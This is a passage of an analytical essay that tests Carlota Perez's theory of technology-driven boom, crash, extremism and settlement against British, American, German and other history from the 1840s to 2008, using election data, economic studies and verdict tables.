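Several important British reforms came before the crisis, although in the model institutions change last. William Gladstone's Railway Regulation Act of 1844 required companies to run cheap services for the public. Gladstone also wanted to cap the companies' returns and let the state buy those that earned too much, but after they protested he delayed both powers for at least 21 years.

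The reforms may even have contributed to the boom. Atta-Darkua, Bruner and Miller (2024), in *Investor reactions to legislative liberalization and the run-up in British share prices*, examined 18 episodes in 1844 and 1845 when Parliament considered laws on companies, railways and free trade. Gains during those episodes added up to 58.7% of the total rise in railway share prices. Other news could have moved prices on the same days, so this association doesn't prove that the laws caused the boom.

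Two better-known reforms also preceded the panic of October 1847. Parliament repealed the Corn Laws in June 1846, after the failure of the Irish potato crop and a long campaign by manufacturers. The Ten Hours Act of June 1847 limited the working day of women and teenagers in textile mills, which reformers had sought since the early 1830s. Both reforms came after railway shares began to fall in 1845, but their causes predated the fall.

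Reform continued after the crash. Mill owners had evaded the ten-hour limit by working people in relays, so in 1850 Parliament fixed the hours during which mills could employ women and teenagers, but let them work half an hour longer on weekdays. In 1867 it extended factory regulation to many other industries. The Second Reform Act that year nearly doubled the electorate and gave the vote to many urban working men. Trade unions gained legal protection for their funds in 1871 and the right to picket peacefully in 1875.

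### Verdicts on the railway surge

| Claim | Closest event | Timing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Collapse of railway shares and panic of 1847 | 18 years after the start of the surge | Hit |
| Extremism | Revolutions on the Continent, 1848 | 1 year after the crash | Partial hit: wrong countries |
| Settlement | Factory laws of 1850 to 1867 | 3 to 20 years after the crash | Hit |

Whether extremism grew after the crash depends partly on how to classify Chartism. Most Chartists campaigned lawfully and so were not extremists. The Newport rising was arguably extremist, but it came eight years before the crash. Even if the whole movement is classed as extremist, it was not clearly larger in 1848 than in 1842.

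Ireland is another difficult case. In July 1848 the nationalist group Young Ireland attempted a rising, and the government suspended habeas corpus there. Ireland belonged to the United Kingdom, which Perez names as the surge's core country, but she places the crash in Great Britain, which excludes Ireland. The rising was little more than a siege of policemen in a farmhouse, and it had far more to do with the famine and British rule than with railway shares.

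The factory laws count as a settlement because inspectors enforced them and they lasted. But they mostly regulated textile mills, the technology of the previous surge, and extended a policy Parliament had adopted before the crash. The union laws came too late to count as part of a settlement.

The franchise was widened in 1867, just within the 20-year limit after the crash of 1847, but there had been a more recent crash. Britain had another railway mania in the 1860s, which Odlyzko estimates was about as large as the 1840s mania in money terms, though considerably smaller relative to the economy. The London finance house Overend Gurney collapsed in 1866, a year before the Second Reform Act, and some contemporaries blamed reckless railway finance. By then Britain was well into Perez's Victorian boom, when, on her account, speculation should have given way to steadier investment.

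## Steel, farmers' revolts and the first welfare laws, 1873 to 1914

Perez starts the third surge in 1875, when Andrew Carnegie opened a steelworks near Pittsburgh. It used the Bessemer process, which makes cheap steel by blowing air through molten iron. Steel rails and steamships soon carried American, Argentine and Australian produce to European cities at prices that many European farmers could not match. Financial crises struck in 1873, 1890 and 1893. How well the period's politics fit the claimed sequence depends on which crisis counts as the crash.

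### Three possible crashes

The Vienna stock exchange collapsed on 9 May 1873, after a boom in railways, banks and property. That September the American bank Jay Cooke & Co. failed because it could not sell enough bonds for the Northern Pacific Railway, and the New York Stock Exchange closed for ten days. Share prices also fell sharply in Berlin, where many of the companies founded after Germany's victory over France in 1871 went bankrupt.

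The crisis of 1890 began in Argentina, where foreigners had lent heavily for railways, ports and waterworks. By November Barings, one of London's leading merchant banks, was close to failure because it held Argentine securities that nobody would buy. The Bank of England and other banks guaranteed its debts, which prevented a general panic in London. Argentina's main banks failed, and its government could not pay its foreign debts.

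In the spring of 1893, more than half of Australia's large banks suspended payments after a property boom in Melbourne. The United States also had a panic that year, and fear that the government would abandon the gold standard made it worse. About 500 banks closed, and by the middle of 1894 bankrupt railway companies owned about a quarter of the country's track.

Perez chooses 1890–93 because she sees the bubble of this surge as a worldwide building boom financed from London. By her figures, between 30 and 50% of British investment went overseas from the 1870s to the 1890s. On average, about 45% of the money reaching the main recipient countries went into transport and utilities. The date is less firm than her others. In *From long waves to great surges* (2015), she calls the dating of surges "inevitably fuzzy" and notes that the third had several collapses, mostly outside the leading economies.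 *The Baring Crisis in a Mexican Mirror* treats Argentina's monetary and fiscal excesses as a principal element in the crisis, so the Argentine boom was not purely about technology either.

The crash of 1873 does not fit the model. It came two years before the third surge began and 44 years after the second began, far too late to be the midpoint crash of the railway age. Even if it marked the end of an exhausted technology, it would fall between two surges, not at a turning point. This is a problem for the model because the 1873 crash influenced German and Austrian politics more than the Baring crisis did.

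### The American Populists

Prices fell for more than twenty years after 1873. According to Advisor Perspectives' *The Market Crash of 1873 and the Depression That Wasn’t* (2026), consumer prices in the United States halved by 1896 while total output grew strongly. American farmers sold wheat for about a dollar a bushel in the early 1880s and about 50 cents in 1894. To repay a $1,000 loan, a farmer had to sell 1,000 bushels at the earlier price and 2,000 at the later one.

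Farmers also blamed the railways. Sharp, Klein and Persson, in *Populism and the First Wave of Globalization*, argue that cheaper transport drew settlers to the frontier, where they received the world price of their crop minus the cost of getting it to market. If wheat sold for 90 cents a bushel in New York, and freight and handling cost 50 cents, the farmer kept 40 cents. If the New York price then fell to 70 cents and the charges stayed the same, the farmer's income halved, although the price had fallen by less than a quarter. Many farmers thought the charges unfair because they often had access to only one railway.

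In 1892 farmers' organizations and their allies formed a national People's Party, known as the Populists. Its platform said that injustice was breeding two classes, "tramps and millionaires". It called for public ownership of the railways, an income tax, and unlimited coinage of silver, which would have raised prices and made debts easier to repay. The party's candidate, James Weaver, won 8.5% of the presidential vote and carried four western states.

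The 1892 election took place several months before the panic of 1893, so the panic cannot explain the Populists' initial rise. It probably helped them grow, since they won about 1.5 million votes in the 1894 congressional elections, compared with Weaver's 1 million. In 1896 the Democrats adopted the silver policy and nominated William Jennings Bryan, whom the Populists also endorsed. Bryan lost to the Republican William McKinley by about 600,000 votes, and by 271 to 176 in the electoral college. The People's Party soon faded, and new supplies of gold ended the deflation that had made silver attractive.

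Studies of the votes partly support the farmers' account of their troubles. Sharp and colleagues find that the Populists did better in 1892 in counties with higher transport costs, especially on the frontier. For 1896, Barry Eichengreen and colleagues link Bryan's support to falling crop prices, poor rail access and high rural interest rates. But *The First Wave of Globalization and the Electoral Populism* (2026), which covers elections from 1870 to 1900, finds that the populist vote was higher in counties with better access to ports. These results may be compatible, since a new railway could expose a county to falling world prices and still leave it with higher freight costs than its competitors.

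Deflation alone may not have ruined farmers. Railway rates and the prices of many things they bought also fell, and most farm mortgages lasted only about five years, so few borrowers carried the same debt through the whole decline. But a farmer who had to renew a loan after a bad harvest could still lose the farm.

The Populists were not extremists. They sought change through elections and constitutional amendments, and neither Bryan nor the party proposed to take away anyone's political rights. Some of their rhetoric was ugly, though. The Jerusalem Post quotes Bryan warning against putting the country "in the hands of the Rothschilds", the Jewish banking family.

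Southern Democrats turned to extremism. Mississippi's Democrats wrote a constitution in 1890 that stripped most Black men of the vote, and Democrats in at least five more southern states passed similar measures between 1895 and 1902. In North Carolina, disenfranchisement was partly a reaction to the Populists, who had allied with the Republicans and won the state legislature in 1894 with the help of Black voters. The Democrats ran a white-supremacist campaign there in 1898, and armed men overthrew the elected city government of Wilmington, killing many Black residents. The panic of 1893 may have contributed by strengthening the Populists, but the campaign to exclude Black voters was older and had its roots in slavery and the Civil War.

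### German antisemitism and the argument over the slump

Germany's antisemitic parties wanted to revoke the equal rights that Jews had gained by 1871. Otto Böckel, a librarian elected to the Reichstag (the national parliament) in 1887, told indebted peasants in Hesse that Jewish cattle dealers and moneylenders had caused their troubles. The parties won five seats in 1890, and in 1893 they won 16 of 397 with about 3.4% of the vote. They had 13 seats after the next election, and quarrels among their leaders kept them weak.

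Antisemitism had more influence through larger organizations. The German Conservative Party, which represented many large landowners, adopted a programme in December 1892 that condemned Jewish influence. The Agrarian League, founded two months later to oppose lower grain tariffs, spread antisemitic propaganda in the countryside. The Conservatives won roughly an eighth of the vote both before and after adopting the new programme.

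In a 1943 article on central Europe, the historian Hans Rosenberg treated the years from 1873 to 1896 as the downward half of a long economic wave. He argued that two decades of falling prices and disappointing profits discredited the liberals, who had promised that free markets would bring prosperity. Landowners and industrialists demanded tariffs, workers turned to socialism, and craftsmen and peasants became receptive to antisemitism. Bismarck, the German chancellor, broke with the liberals in 1878–79 and governed with the support of the protectionists. Rosenberg later developed the argument into a book, *Grosse Depression und Bismarckzeit* (1967).

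The economic historian S. B. Saul argued against the idea of such a slump in *The Myth of the Great Depression*, a book about Britain. He found falling prices but no single depression. Output kept growing, real wages rose, and good and bad years alternated as usual. Industries ran into difficulty at different times and for different reasons, and some weaknesses that historians had blamed on the slump continued long after 1896.

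Saul's evidence does not refute Rosenberg, who was writing about other countries. The slump looks most real in Austria. Schulze (1997), in *The machine-building industry and Austria's great depression after 1873*, finds that figures for machinery output and investment support the idea of a great depression there. Capital moved from Austria to Hungary after the crash and did not return until the early 1890s. In Germany a severe slump lasted until about 1879, but industry then grew quickly, so a continuous depression cannot explain why the antisemites did best in 1893. Rosenberg's case is stronger if it rests on low farm prices and lasting public distrust of the stock exchange, neither of which requires a long wave.

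Austrian antisemites did better than German ones. *The 1873 stock exchange crash and a new type of anti-Semitism* describes how the crash dashed Jewish hopes of winning full social equality through assimilation, while industrial change unsettled craftsmen and small producers. Karl Lueger drew on such resentments to build a mass party and became mayor of Vienna in 1897.

### Technology, money or trade

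Contemporaries blamed bankers for the fall in prices. The historian Liaquat Ahamed partly agrees, arguing in his book *1873* (2026) that governments made money scarce by abandoning silver for gold. In *When Globalization Unravels*, a review of the book, James (2026) thinks this gives too much weight to the decisions of a few politicians. James mainly blames the steamship for farmers' misery on both sides of the Atlantic, because it flooded markets with cheap food, which made life better for urban workers.

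If James is right, trade and technology were not competing causes, because the new ships and railways created much of the trade. Scarce gold and cheap transport also hurt somewhat different groups. A shortage of money tends to lower all prices, which hurts anyone in debt, while cheap transport hurts European grain farmers in particular, whether or not they owe money.

But new technology did not determine the political result. Cheap grain also reached Denmark and Britain, but neither developed a significant antisemitic party. Danish farmers imported the grain as feed and sold butter and bacon, while Britain kept free trade and let much of its wheat farming shrink. The link between political backlash and a stock market crash is weaker still. American farmers had organized before the panic of 1893, and antisemites were gaining seats in Germany in the early 1890s, when the country had only a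 minor banking crisis.

### Swedish workers and electric power

While farmers and craftsmen were defending incomes they already had, workers in growing industries could use a new technology to demand more. In *More Power to the People*, Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo examined strikes in 2,470 Swedish parishes as electric power spread. The share of parishes connected to a power grid rose from less than 5% in 1906 to more than 40% ten years later.

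Electricity may have reached growing industrial towns first, so simply comparing parishes with and without power could mislead. Molinder and colleagues therefore used the location of two large state power stations, at Olidan in the west and Älvkarleby in the east. Sweden built them to harness big rivers and planned from the start to link them. The 192 parishes connected along the route got power largely because they happened to lie between the two stations. In 1900, these parishes had resembled others in size, most occupations and number of strikes.

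After connection, strikes increased by about 11% more in these parishes than elsewhere. This percentage is based on one plus the number of strikes, a common adjustment when many places have none, so it understates the change. A parish with the average of 0.3 strikes in a period would have had roughly 0.15 more, an increase of about half. The number of workers on strike, measured in the same way, rose by about 42%.

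Hardly any of these workers objected to electricity itself. Among several thousand strikes between 1891 and 1920, Molinder and colleagues found only two that openly aimed to block a new technology. They also found that "offensive" strikes, for higher wages, rose by nearly 10%, while "defensive" strikes, against wage cuts or layoffs, rose by about 3%. But defensive strikes were so rare to begin with that their increase was at least as large in proportion, and the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap when the strikes are split by sector.

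The location of the strikes is better evidence that workers wanted a share of the gains. The increase came in parishes that were already industrial, while farm workers, whose jobs electric motors threatened most, did not strike significantly more. Connected parishes also gained jobs, and their labour force was about 11% larger than it would otherwise have been. However, Swedish farm workers had no lasting national union until 1918, so they may have been too weak to strike rather than content.

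In the Swing riots, English labourers broke threshing machines most often where they had little other work, whereas Swedish workers went on strike where employers needed them. The Swedish strikes came in the deployment period, when Perez expects gains to be distributed more widely, which suggests that workers sometimes have to fight for that distribution.

### Welfare, antitrust and the Federal Reserve

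Germany introduced compulsory sickness insurance in 1883, accident insurance in 1884, and old-age and disability pensions in 1889. Bismarck hoped to win workers away from the Social Democrats, whose organizations he had banned in 1878. Neither the ban nor the insurance laws stopped the party from winning nearly a fifth of the vote in 1890, but the insurance system lasted. The laws came 10 to 16 years after the crash of 1873 and before the crash that Perez dates to 1890–93.

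Choosing 1873 would therefore make the German settlement a hit instead of a miss, but it would not produce the full sequence. The crash would come too early, and no extremist party came near a tenth of the vote within ten years. The Social Democrats came near a tenth, and the government answered them with an emergency law, but they do not count as extremist here because they mostly worked through elections and their 1875 programme promised to use legal means.

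Britain acted later, with a law of 1897 that made many employers pay compensation for accidents at work. In 1908 Parliament introduced pensions for poor people over 70. The National Insurance Act of 1911, partly modelled on the German system, covered sickness for most manual workers and unemployment in industries such as shipbuilding and engineering. Surveys of urban poverty, the poor health of army recruits and the growth of the Labour Party influenced these laws more than the Baring crisis, which had little to do with them.

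In the United States, Congress began regulating railways in 1887 and outlawed monopolies in the Sherman Act of 1890, but neither law achieved much at first. They became more effective in the Progressive Era, the period of reform from the 1890s to the First World War. The Hepburn Act of 1906 let a federal commission set maximum railway rates, which farmers had long wanted. In 1911 the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil, the company that dominated American oil refining. In 1913 the country adopted an income tax and created the Federal Reserve, its central bank. The Federal Reserve was more directly a response to another banking panic, in 1907, but several of the other reforms had been Populist demands.

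### Verdicts on the steel surge

| Claim | Closest event | Timing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | American panic of 1893 | 18 years after the start of the surge | Hit |
| Extremism | Radical risings in Argentina, 1893 | 3 years after the Baring crisis | Partial hit: wrong country |
| Settlement | American railway and banking laws, 1906 to 1913 | 13 to 20 years after the panic of 1893 | Hit |

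The Argentine Radicals took up arms against a government that stayed in power by rigging elections, and it sent troops against them. Financial collapse had helped discredit that government, so the connection to the crash is closer than in Ireland in 1798. But an earlier rising had forced out the president in mid-1890, months before Barings nearly failed. Argentina did not complete the sequence either. Its main political reform, a secret and compulsory ballot for men, came in 1912, 22 years after the crash, and did not change who bore the costs of any technology.

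The verdict on extremism is the least certain of the three because of the American South. If the campaign against Black voters counts as a rise in extremism, the United States had a crash, extremism and a settlement in the right order, and the steel surge would be the first to show the full sequence. We do not count it because the test is based on votes and national office. The movement's laws clearly spread after 1893, but its electoral strength did not grow. Southern Democrats won about a tenth of the national presidential vote in both 1892 and 1896, and they had already sat in Congress for decades.

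The good years ended in August 1914, when the countries that had gained most from steel went to war with each other. In Perez's model, such periods end through gradual exhaustion. She dates the next surge from Ford's Model T in 1908, so much of the American and British settlement, including national insurance and the Federal Reserve, came after that surge had begun.

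## Mass production, fascism and the post-war settlement, 1908 to 1973

The First World War began six years into the fourth surge, and the 1920s brought a boom in cars, radio and electricity. The boom ended with the crash of 1929, which was followed by the worst slump on record and a Nazi government in Germany. By 1950, most rich democracies had strong trade unions and a welfare state. This surge fits the claimed sequence of boom, crash, extremism and settlement more closely than any earlier one. But the stages took place in different countries, and the Second World War came between the extremism and much of the settlement.

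### Cars, radio and the Wall Street boom

Ford sold the Model T for about $850 in 1908 and for less than $300 by the mid-1920s. Much of the price cut came from the moving assembly line, which Ford introduced in 1913. A conveyor brought each car to workers who each repeated one small task, and the time to assemble a chassis fell from over 12 hours to about an hour and a half. Americans had about 8 million cars on the road in 1920 and 23 million in 1929.

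Shares in the new industries rose even faster. The Radio Corporation of America had never paid a dividend, yet its share price went from $85 to $420 during 1928. Many investors borrowed much of the price from their brokers, so a modest fall could wipe out the money they had put in and force them to sell. On 28 and 29 October 1929 the Dow Jones index of leading industrial shares lost nearly a quarter of its value. By July 1932 it was 89% below its peak.

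This crash fits Perez's description of a major technology bubble better than the canal panic or the Baring crisis. But it probably did not cause the Great Depression by itself. Most economists put more weight on bank failures and the gold standard, which pushed governments to keep interest rates high whenever they were losing gold. About 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933, which makes this a systemic financial crisis. By 1933, about a quarter of American workers were unemployed.

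### The Nazi vote, 1928 to 1932

Germany's recovery in the 1920s depended on foreign loans, many of them American. These loans began to decline in 1928, partly because Wall Street offered better returns, so the American boom was hurting Germany even before it ended. German industrial output then fell by 40%. The election results below come from the Deutscher Bundestag's *Reichstagswahlergebnisse und Mandate in der Weimarer Republik*.

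| Reichstag election | Nazi vote | Communist vote | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | 2.6% | 10.6% | 17 months before the Wall Street crash |
| September 1930 | 18.3% | 13.1% | 11 months after the crash |
| July 1932 | 37.4% | 14.6% | A year after the German banking crisis |
| November 1932 | 33.1% | 16.9% | Economy starting to improve |

The order is what the model predicts, but the Nazis' rise began slightly too early to fit it. In Baden, in the south-west, they won about 7% in a state election on 27 October 1929, three days after the first panic on Wall Street and far too soon for it to have caused job losses there. Their support came mainly from Protestant farmers. Omland (2008) describes similar early gains in rural Schleswig-Holstein, where farmers were struggling with debt and low prices. In December 1929 the Nazis won 11.3% in Thuringia, and soon afterwards gained their first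 ministerial post in any German state.

The crash therefore did not start the Nazi movement, though without it the movement might have stayed small. The Nazis and their allies won 6.5% of the vote in May 1924, after the hyperinflation, but only 3% that December, as the economy recovered. The slump later gave the Nazis enough votes to make their support worth seeking, but it did not oblige anyone to give them power. They lost votes in November 1932, but President Paul von Hindenburg still appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933, on the advice of conservatives who expected to control him.

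### Towns that depended on Danatbank

The Nazi vote doubled between the elections of September 1930 and July 1932, and Germany had a banking crisis in between. A large Austrian bank collapsed in May 1931, and foreigners began withdrawing money from German banks too. Danatbank, the second-largest bank in Germany, had lent the equivalent of 80% of its capital to Nordwolle, a textile company that speculated, hid its losses and went bankrupt. The central bank was short of gold and could do little to help, and a quarrel with France ended any hope of foreign support. Danatbank failed in July, depositors at other banks rushed to withdraw their savings, and the government closed the banks.

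Doerr, Gissler and colleagues (2021), in *Financial crises and political radicalization*, tested whether Danatbank's failure won votes for the Nazis. They compared 209 German towns and cities, controlling for region, population, religion and the share of manual workers. They counted a place as exposed if it had a Danatbank branch or if the bank's corporate clients held an above-average share of local company assets. Almost half of the places were exposed.

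Between 1928 and 1934, incomes in towns exposed to Danatbank fell by 7.8 percentage points more than elsewhere, against an average fall of 14.4%. The Nazi vote rose by 2.9 points more in exposed towns, against an average gain of 17.2 points. These towns had not voted more heavily for the Nazis than other towns in any national election before the bank failed, including the one in 1930. Danatbank's customers were not unusually risky either, since they carried no more debt than companies that used the other big banks.

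The electoral effect depended on a town's history of antisemitism. Exposure to Danatbank added 6 points to the Nazi gain in towns where antisemitic parties had won votes before the First World War, and 1.9 points where they had won none. Doerr and colleagues found almost the same contrast between towns that had ever had a pogrom and those that had not.

Dresdner Bank failed in the same crisis, and towns that depended on it lost about as much income, but their Nazi vote did not surge in the same way. Publicity probably explains the difference. Danatbank's head, Jakob Goldschmidt, was Jewish, and Nazi newspapers blamed him personally for the crisis, while they mostly ignored Dresdner Bank's managers, several of whom were also Jewish. Income losses account for no more than about a tenth of Danatbank's effect on the vote, though this may be an underestimate, since the only income figures are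 from 1928 and 1934 and miss the worst of the slump.

People who became poorer were more likely to vote for the Nazis when the party could blame their losses on a group that their neighbours already disliked. The effect continued after 1933, when attacks on synagogues and deportations of Jews were more common in the exposed towns.

The study is strong evidence that the bank failure won the Nazis votes, but much weaker evidence that it brought them to power. If exposure added 2.9 points in slightly under half of the towns, it accounted for about 1.3 points of the average gain of 17.2. The crisis probably had a larger effect than this, because the nationwide panic also hurt towns with no link to Danatbank, and comparing towns cannot detect a loss they all shared. Even so, the Nazis finished almost 16 points ahead of the next party in July 1932.

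### Which countries turned to extremists

Germany is the best-known example, so it may give a misleading idea of how depressions usually affect politics. De Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke (2013), in *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s*, collected the results of 171 elections in 28 countries between 1919 and 1939. They counted votes for parties that wanted to overthrow the political system, which is close to this report's definition of extremism. The average vote for such far-right parties rose from 1.2% before the crash to a peak of 7.4% after it, while the Communist average rose only from 2.8% to 4%.

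The averages conceal very large differences. The table combines vote shares from de Bromhead and colleagues with the classification of pre-war democracy in *The Real Lessons of the Interwar Years* (Cornell, Møller and Skaaning, 2017).

| Country | Far-right vote, last election by 1929 | Highest far-right vote afterwards | Ten years of democracy before the First World War? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.6% | 43.2% (1932) | No |
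| Romania | 1.2% | 25.1% (1937) | No |
| Belgium | 0% | 18.6% (1936) | Yes |
| Netherlands | 0% | 4.2% (1937) | Yes |
| Sweden | 0% | 0.7% (1936) | No |
| Britain | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| United States | 0% | 0% | Yes |

The German figure for 1932 includes the German National People's Party, a conservative party that had turned against democracy.

Weak economic growth over three years or more predicted a higher far-right vote, but a single bad year made little difference, perhaps because people can put up with a short slump but lose faith in the system during a long one. The relationship almost disappeared in countries that had been democracies before 1914. There the far-right vote rose by less than 1.5 percentage points after 1929, compared with over 10 points in the other countries, or about 6 if Germany is excluded. Defeat in the First World War also mattered. The far right gained more than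 8 points in the defeated countries, even excluding Germany, compared with 2.5 points in the rest.

De Bromhead and colleagues estimate that Germany's economic collapse between 1928 and 1932 accounts for about 5 points of a 40-point rise in the far-right vote, or nearly 8 points if the effect of growth can differ between old and new democracies. Most of the rise must have had other causes, or come from a combination of causes that an average across countries cannot capture.

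The United States fits the model least well. It was the core country, and its slump was about as deep as Germany's, yet no extremist party won even 1% of the vote. Americans did support populists such as Senator Huey Long of Louisiana, who promised to confiscate large fortunes, and the radio priest Charles Coughlin, who attacked bankers and later Jews. But Long was murdered in 1935, and the presidential candidate Coughlin backed in 1936 won less than 2% of the vote. Winner-takes-all elections made it hard for a new party to grow, and Franklin Roosevelt's Democrats gave angry voters an alternative to the government they blamed for the slump.

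Britain had already been through a post-war slump and the General Strike of 1926, which the press treated as a near-revolution, according to The American Interest's *Resilient Democracies* (2018). The Labour government split over spending cuts in 1931. But Britain's slump was much milder than the American one, and the Conservatives left little room for Oswald Mosley's fascists.

In Sweden, the Social Democrats took office in 1932 and agreed to support farm prices in return for the farmers' party's backing for spending on public works. Denmark's main parties reached a similar agreement on 30 January 1933, the day Hitler became chancellor. Danish Nazis won less than 2% of the vote in 1939, although the Depression had hit both farming and industry hard. Cornell and colleagues think such cooperation showed voters that democratic politics could still help them. If they are right, the Scandinavian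 settlements helped to prevent extremism, whereas in the model extremism comes first and makes a settlement necessary.

### Extremists who did not wait for the crash

The Bolsheviks took power in Russia in November 1917, 12 years before the 1929 crash. Three years of war had ruined the army and left the cities short of food. Most Russians were still peasants, and mass production had hardly arrived. In Italy, the king made Benito Mussolini prime minister in October 1922, after two years of street fighting between fascists and the left. Italy's slump of 1920 and 1921 was part of the adjustment from war to peace and did not follow a technology bubble.

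Many other new democracies also collapsed in the 1920s. *Economic Crisis and Democratic Breakdown in the Interwar Years* (Møller, Schmotz and Skaaning, 2015) counts 23 democratic breakdowns between the wars, nine of them before the Depression, including those in Poland and Lithuania in 1926. The other 14 came in the following decade, when fewer democracies remained to fail. Democracies were therefore already failing at a high rate before the crash, but the Depression does seem to have made collapse more likely. In a year-by-year analysis of 33 countries, Møller and colleagues found that poor growth over three years raised the risk of breakdown.

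The First World War explains more of this pattern than the technology does. It brought down empires, created weak new states, left millions of men used to violence and gave the defeated countries a grievance. Perez could reply that the crash turned existing anger into mass support, which is true of Germany. But then the model would require a major war as well as a technology bubble, and neither the railway mania nor the Baring crisis came soon after a major war.

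Even in the United States, the main extremist surge came during the boom. The Ku Klux Klan, which wanted to keep Black people, Catholics, Jews and immigrants out of public life, had between 2 and 5 million members at its height in the mid-1920s, and it helped to elect governors and senators. It lost most of its members within a few years, after scandals among its leaders, and had few left when the Depression began. The Klan was not a party, so its membership is hard to compare with a vote share, but its rise and decline do not fit a sequence in which the crash comes first and extremism follows.

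### What the Depression produced

Roosevelt took office in March 1933, in the middle of a banking panic. His programmes over the next five years, known as the New Deal, included emergency relief and public works, but their most lasting parts were laws. The Banking Act of 1933 insured bank deposits and separated ordinary banks from investment banks. The Securities and Exchange Commission began regulating the stock market in 1934. In 1935 Congress created old-age pensions and unemployment insurance through the Social Security Act, and in 1938 it set a minimum wage and moved towards a 40-hour week.

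The Wagner Act of 1935 did the most to change the balance of power inside factories. It protected workers' right to form unions and required employers to bargain collectively with a union that most of their workers had chosen. Many employers ignored the law at first. At the end of 1936, General Motors workers occupied plants in Flint, Michigan, that made parts for much of the company. They stayed for 44 days, until the company recognized their union. American unions had about 3 million members in 1933 and 14 million in 1945.

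These laws were a response to the Depression. They passed before the United States entered the war, and several directly addressed the bank failures, speculation and unemployment of the previous few years. But Social Security and the Wagner Act excluded farm labourers and domestic servants, and therefore most Black workers, partly because Roosevelt needed the votes of southern Democrats.

Perez thinks resistance to the New Deal may have been a root cause of the long stagnation of the 1930s, and that only wartime cooperation between government and industry made business accept the full welfare state. The claim about stagnation is doubtful, because American output grew by more than 8% a year from 1933 to 1937, before a new recession set in. Millions remained unemployed despite this growth because the economy had fallen so far.

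### What followed the war

The Second World War did far more than the New Deal to reduce inequality. In the tax data that Perez uses, the share of income going to the top tenth of Americans was still about 45% in 1940, after seven years of the New Deal. By 1944 it had fallen to its post-war level of about a third. Wartime wage controls raised the lowest pay fastest, full employment strengthened the unions, and the top rate of income tax reached 94%. Some scholars think mass mobilization for war is the main reason governments have ever taxed the rich so heavily.

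The international part of the settlement also dates from the war. In July 1944 delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods in New Hampshire and agreed to fix their currencies to the dollar, which foreign governments could exchange for gold at $35 an ounce. They allowed governments to restrict flows of money across borders and set up the International Monetary Fund to lend to countries that ran short of reserves. The war made the agreement possible by leaving the United States strong enough to underwrite it, but the design drew on the Depression. In 1931 Germany could not support its banks while foreigners were withdrawing their money, and the new rules would have let it stop the withdrawals and borrow reserves.

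The effect of war was clearest in Britain. It passed no equivalent of the New Deal in the 1930s, though unemployment stayed above 10% for most of the decade. In 1942 the civil servant William Beveridge proposed a single system of insurance against sickness, unemployment and old age. The Labour government elected in 1945 enacted most of the plan the next year and opened the National Health Service in 1948. Rationing, bombing and conscription had accustomed people to shared sacrifice and a powerful state, though voters also remembered the unemployment of the 1930s.

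Sweden's experience suggests that the war was not essential to the post-war settlement. Sweden stayed neutral, but it introduced a better pension for all old people and a universal child allowance in the same years. Swedish unions and employers had already signed a national agreement in 1938 on how to bargain and settle disputes, and it lasted for decades.

### What mass production contributed

Mass production made the slump worse in at least one way. A family can put off buying a car for years but must keep buying bread, so demand for the new goods collapsed when people feared for their jobs. American factories built about three-quarters fewer cars in 1932 than in 1929, and layoffs spread to makers of steel, glass and rubber.

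Tractors and lorries may also have contributed to the farmers' troubles. They replaced millions of horses in the 1920s, which freed land that had grown feed and added to a glut of food. Low farm prices had other causes, especially the extra land that farmers overseas had ploughed up during the war. The link between motor vehicles and the rural Nazi vote is plausible, but much less direct than the link between threshing machines and the Swing riots.

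Factory workers were not the Nazis' main supporters. *Takeoff Point for the National Socialist Party* (1975) gives an example from Gaggenau, in Baden, where the Daimler-Benz car factory had just laid off 600 workers and was planning to lay off 700 more when the town voted in October 1929. The Nazis came well behind both the Social Democrats and the Communists there. One town is weak evidence, but across Germany too, the unemployed tended to vote Communist, while the Nazis gained more from farmers, shopkeepers and other members of the middle class.

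Mass production's clearest political effect was on the post-war settlement. An assembly line depends on every section working, so a few thousand strikers at Flint could stop production across General Motors. This gave them bargaining power similar to what Swedish workers had gained from electricity a generation earlier. Employers also had a reason to compromise, since high output per worker could pay for high wages, and well-paid workers bought cars. But mass production did not guarantee a compromise. In Germany, the Nazis abolished free unions within months of taking power.

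### Verdicts on the mass-production surge

| Claim | Closest event | Timing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Wall Street crash of 1929 | 21 years after the start of the surge | Hit |
| Extremism | Rise of the Nazis, 1930 to 1933 | 1 to 4 years after the crash | Partial hit: wrong country |
| Settlement | New Deal laws, 1933 to 1938 | 4 to 9 years after the crash | Hit |

The conclusion about extremism is firmer here than for the steel surge, because it holds under all of Perez's published dates. This partial hit is also much stronger than the earlier ones, because the American slump and the loss of American loans helped the Nazis.

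Germany comes closest to a complete sequence of its own, if the banking crisis of 1931 counts as its crash. The Nazis entered government two years later, and West Germany passed lasting laws on collective bargaining in 1949 and on workers' seats on the boards of coal and steel companies in 1951, just inside the 20-year limit. But the 1931 crisis was a run on banks and the currency, set off partly by a wool company's losses, rather than the end of a technology bubble. German shares had peaked in 1927, and both laws came too late if the 20 years are counted from then. The settlement also owed at least as much to the Allies, who had defeated and occupied the country, as to any bargain among Germans.

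## The crashes of 2000 and 2008 and what financial crises do to votes

Perez starts the fifth surge in 1971, when Intel released its first microprocessor. After three decades of growth in computing, technology shares collapsed in 2000, with little effect on politics. The crisis of 2008 affected politics far more, although it began with mortgages rather than a new technology.

### Two crashes, eight years apart

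The index of shares on the Nasdaq, where most American technology companies were listed, fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. The recession of 2001 lasted eight months, and American unemployment peaked at 6.3% in 2003. The president's party gained seats in the 2002 midterm elections, which rarely happens, although the attacks of 11 September 2001 probably had more to do with that than the economy did. In France, Jean-Marie Le Pen of the far-right National Front won about 17% in the first round of the 2002 presidential election. This was only two points more than in 1995, but it put him in the final round, which shocked the country.

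The 2008 crisis was much worse. American lenders had given mortgages to people who could repay only if house prices kept rising, and banks had packaged the loans into securities and sold them around the world. When prices fell, nobody knew which banks held the worst loans, so banks stopped lending to one another. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, and governments rescued many other banks with public money. American output fell by about 4%, and unemployment reached 10% in October 2009.

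The bank rescues angered the Tea Party on the American right and Occupy Wall Street on the left. In Greece, where the crisis turned into a government debt crisis, the neo-Nazi party Golden Dawn rose from 0.3% of the vote in 2009 to 7% in 2012.

### Perez's double bubble

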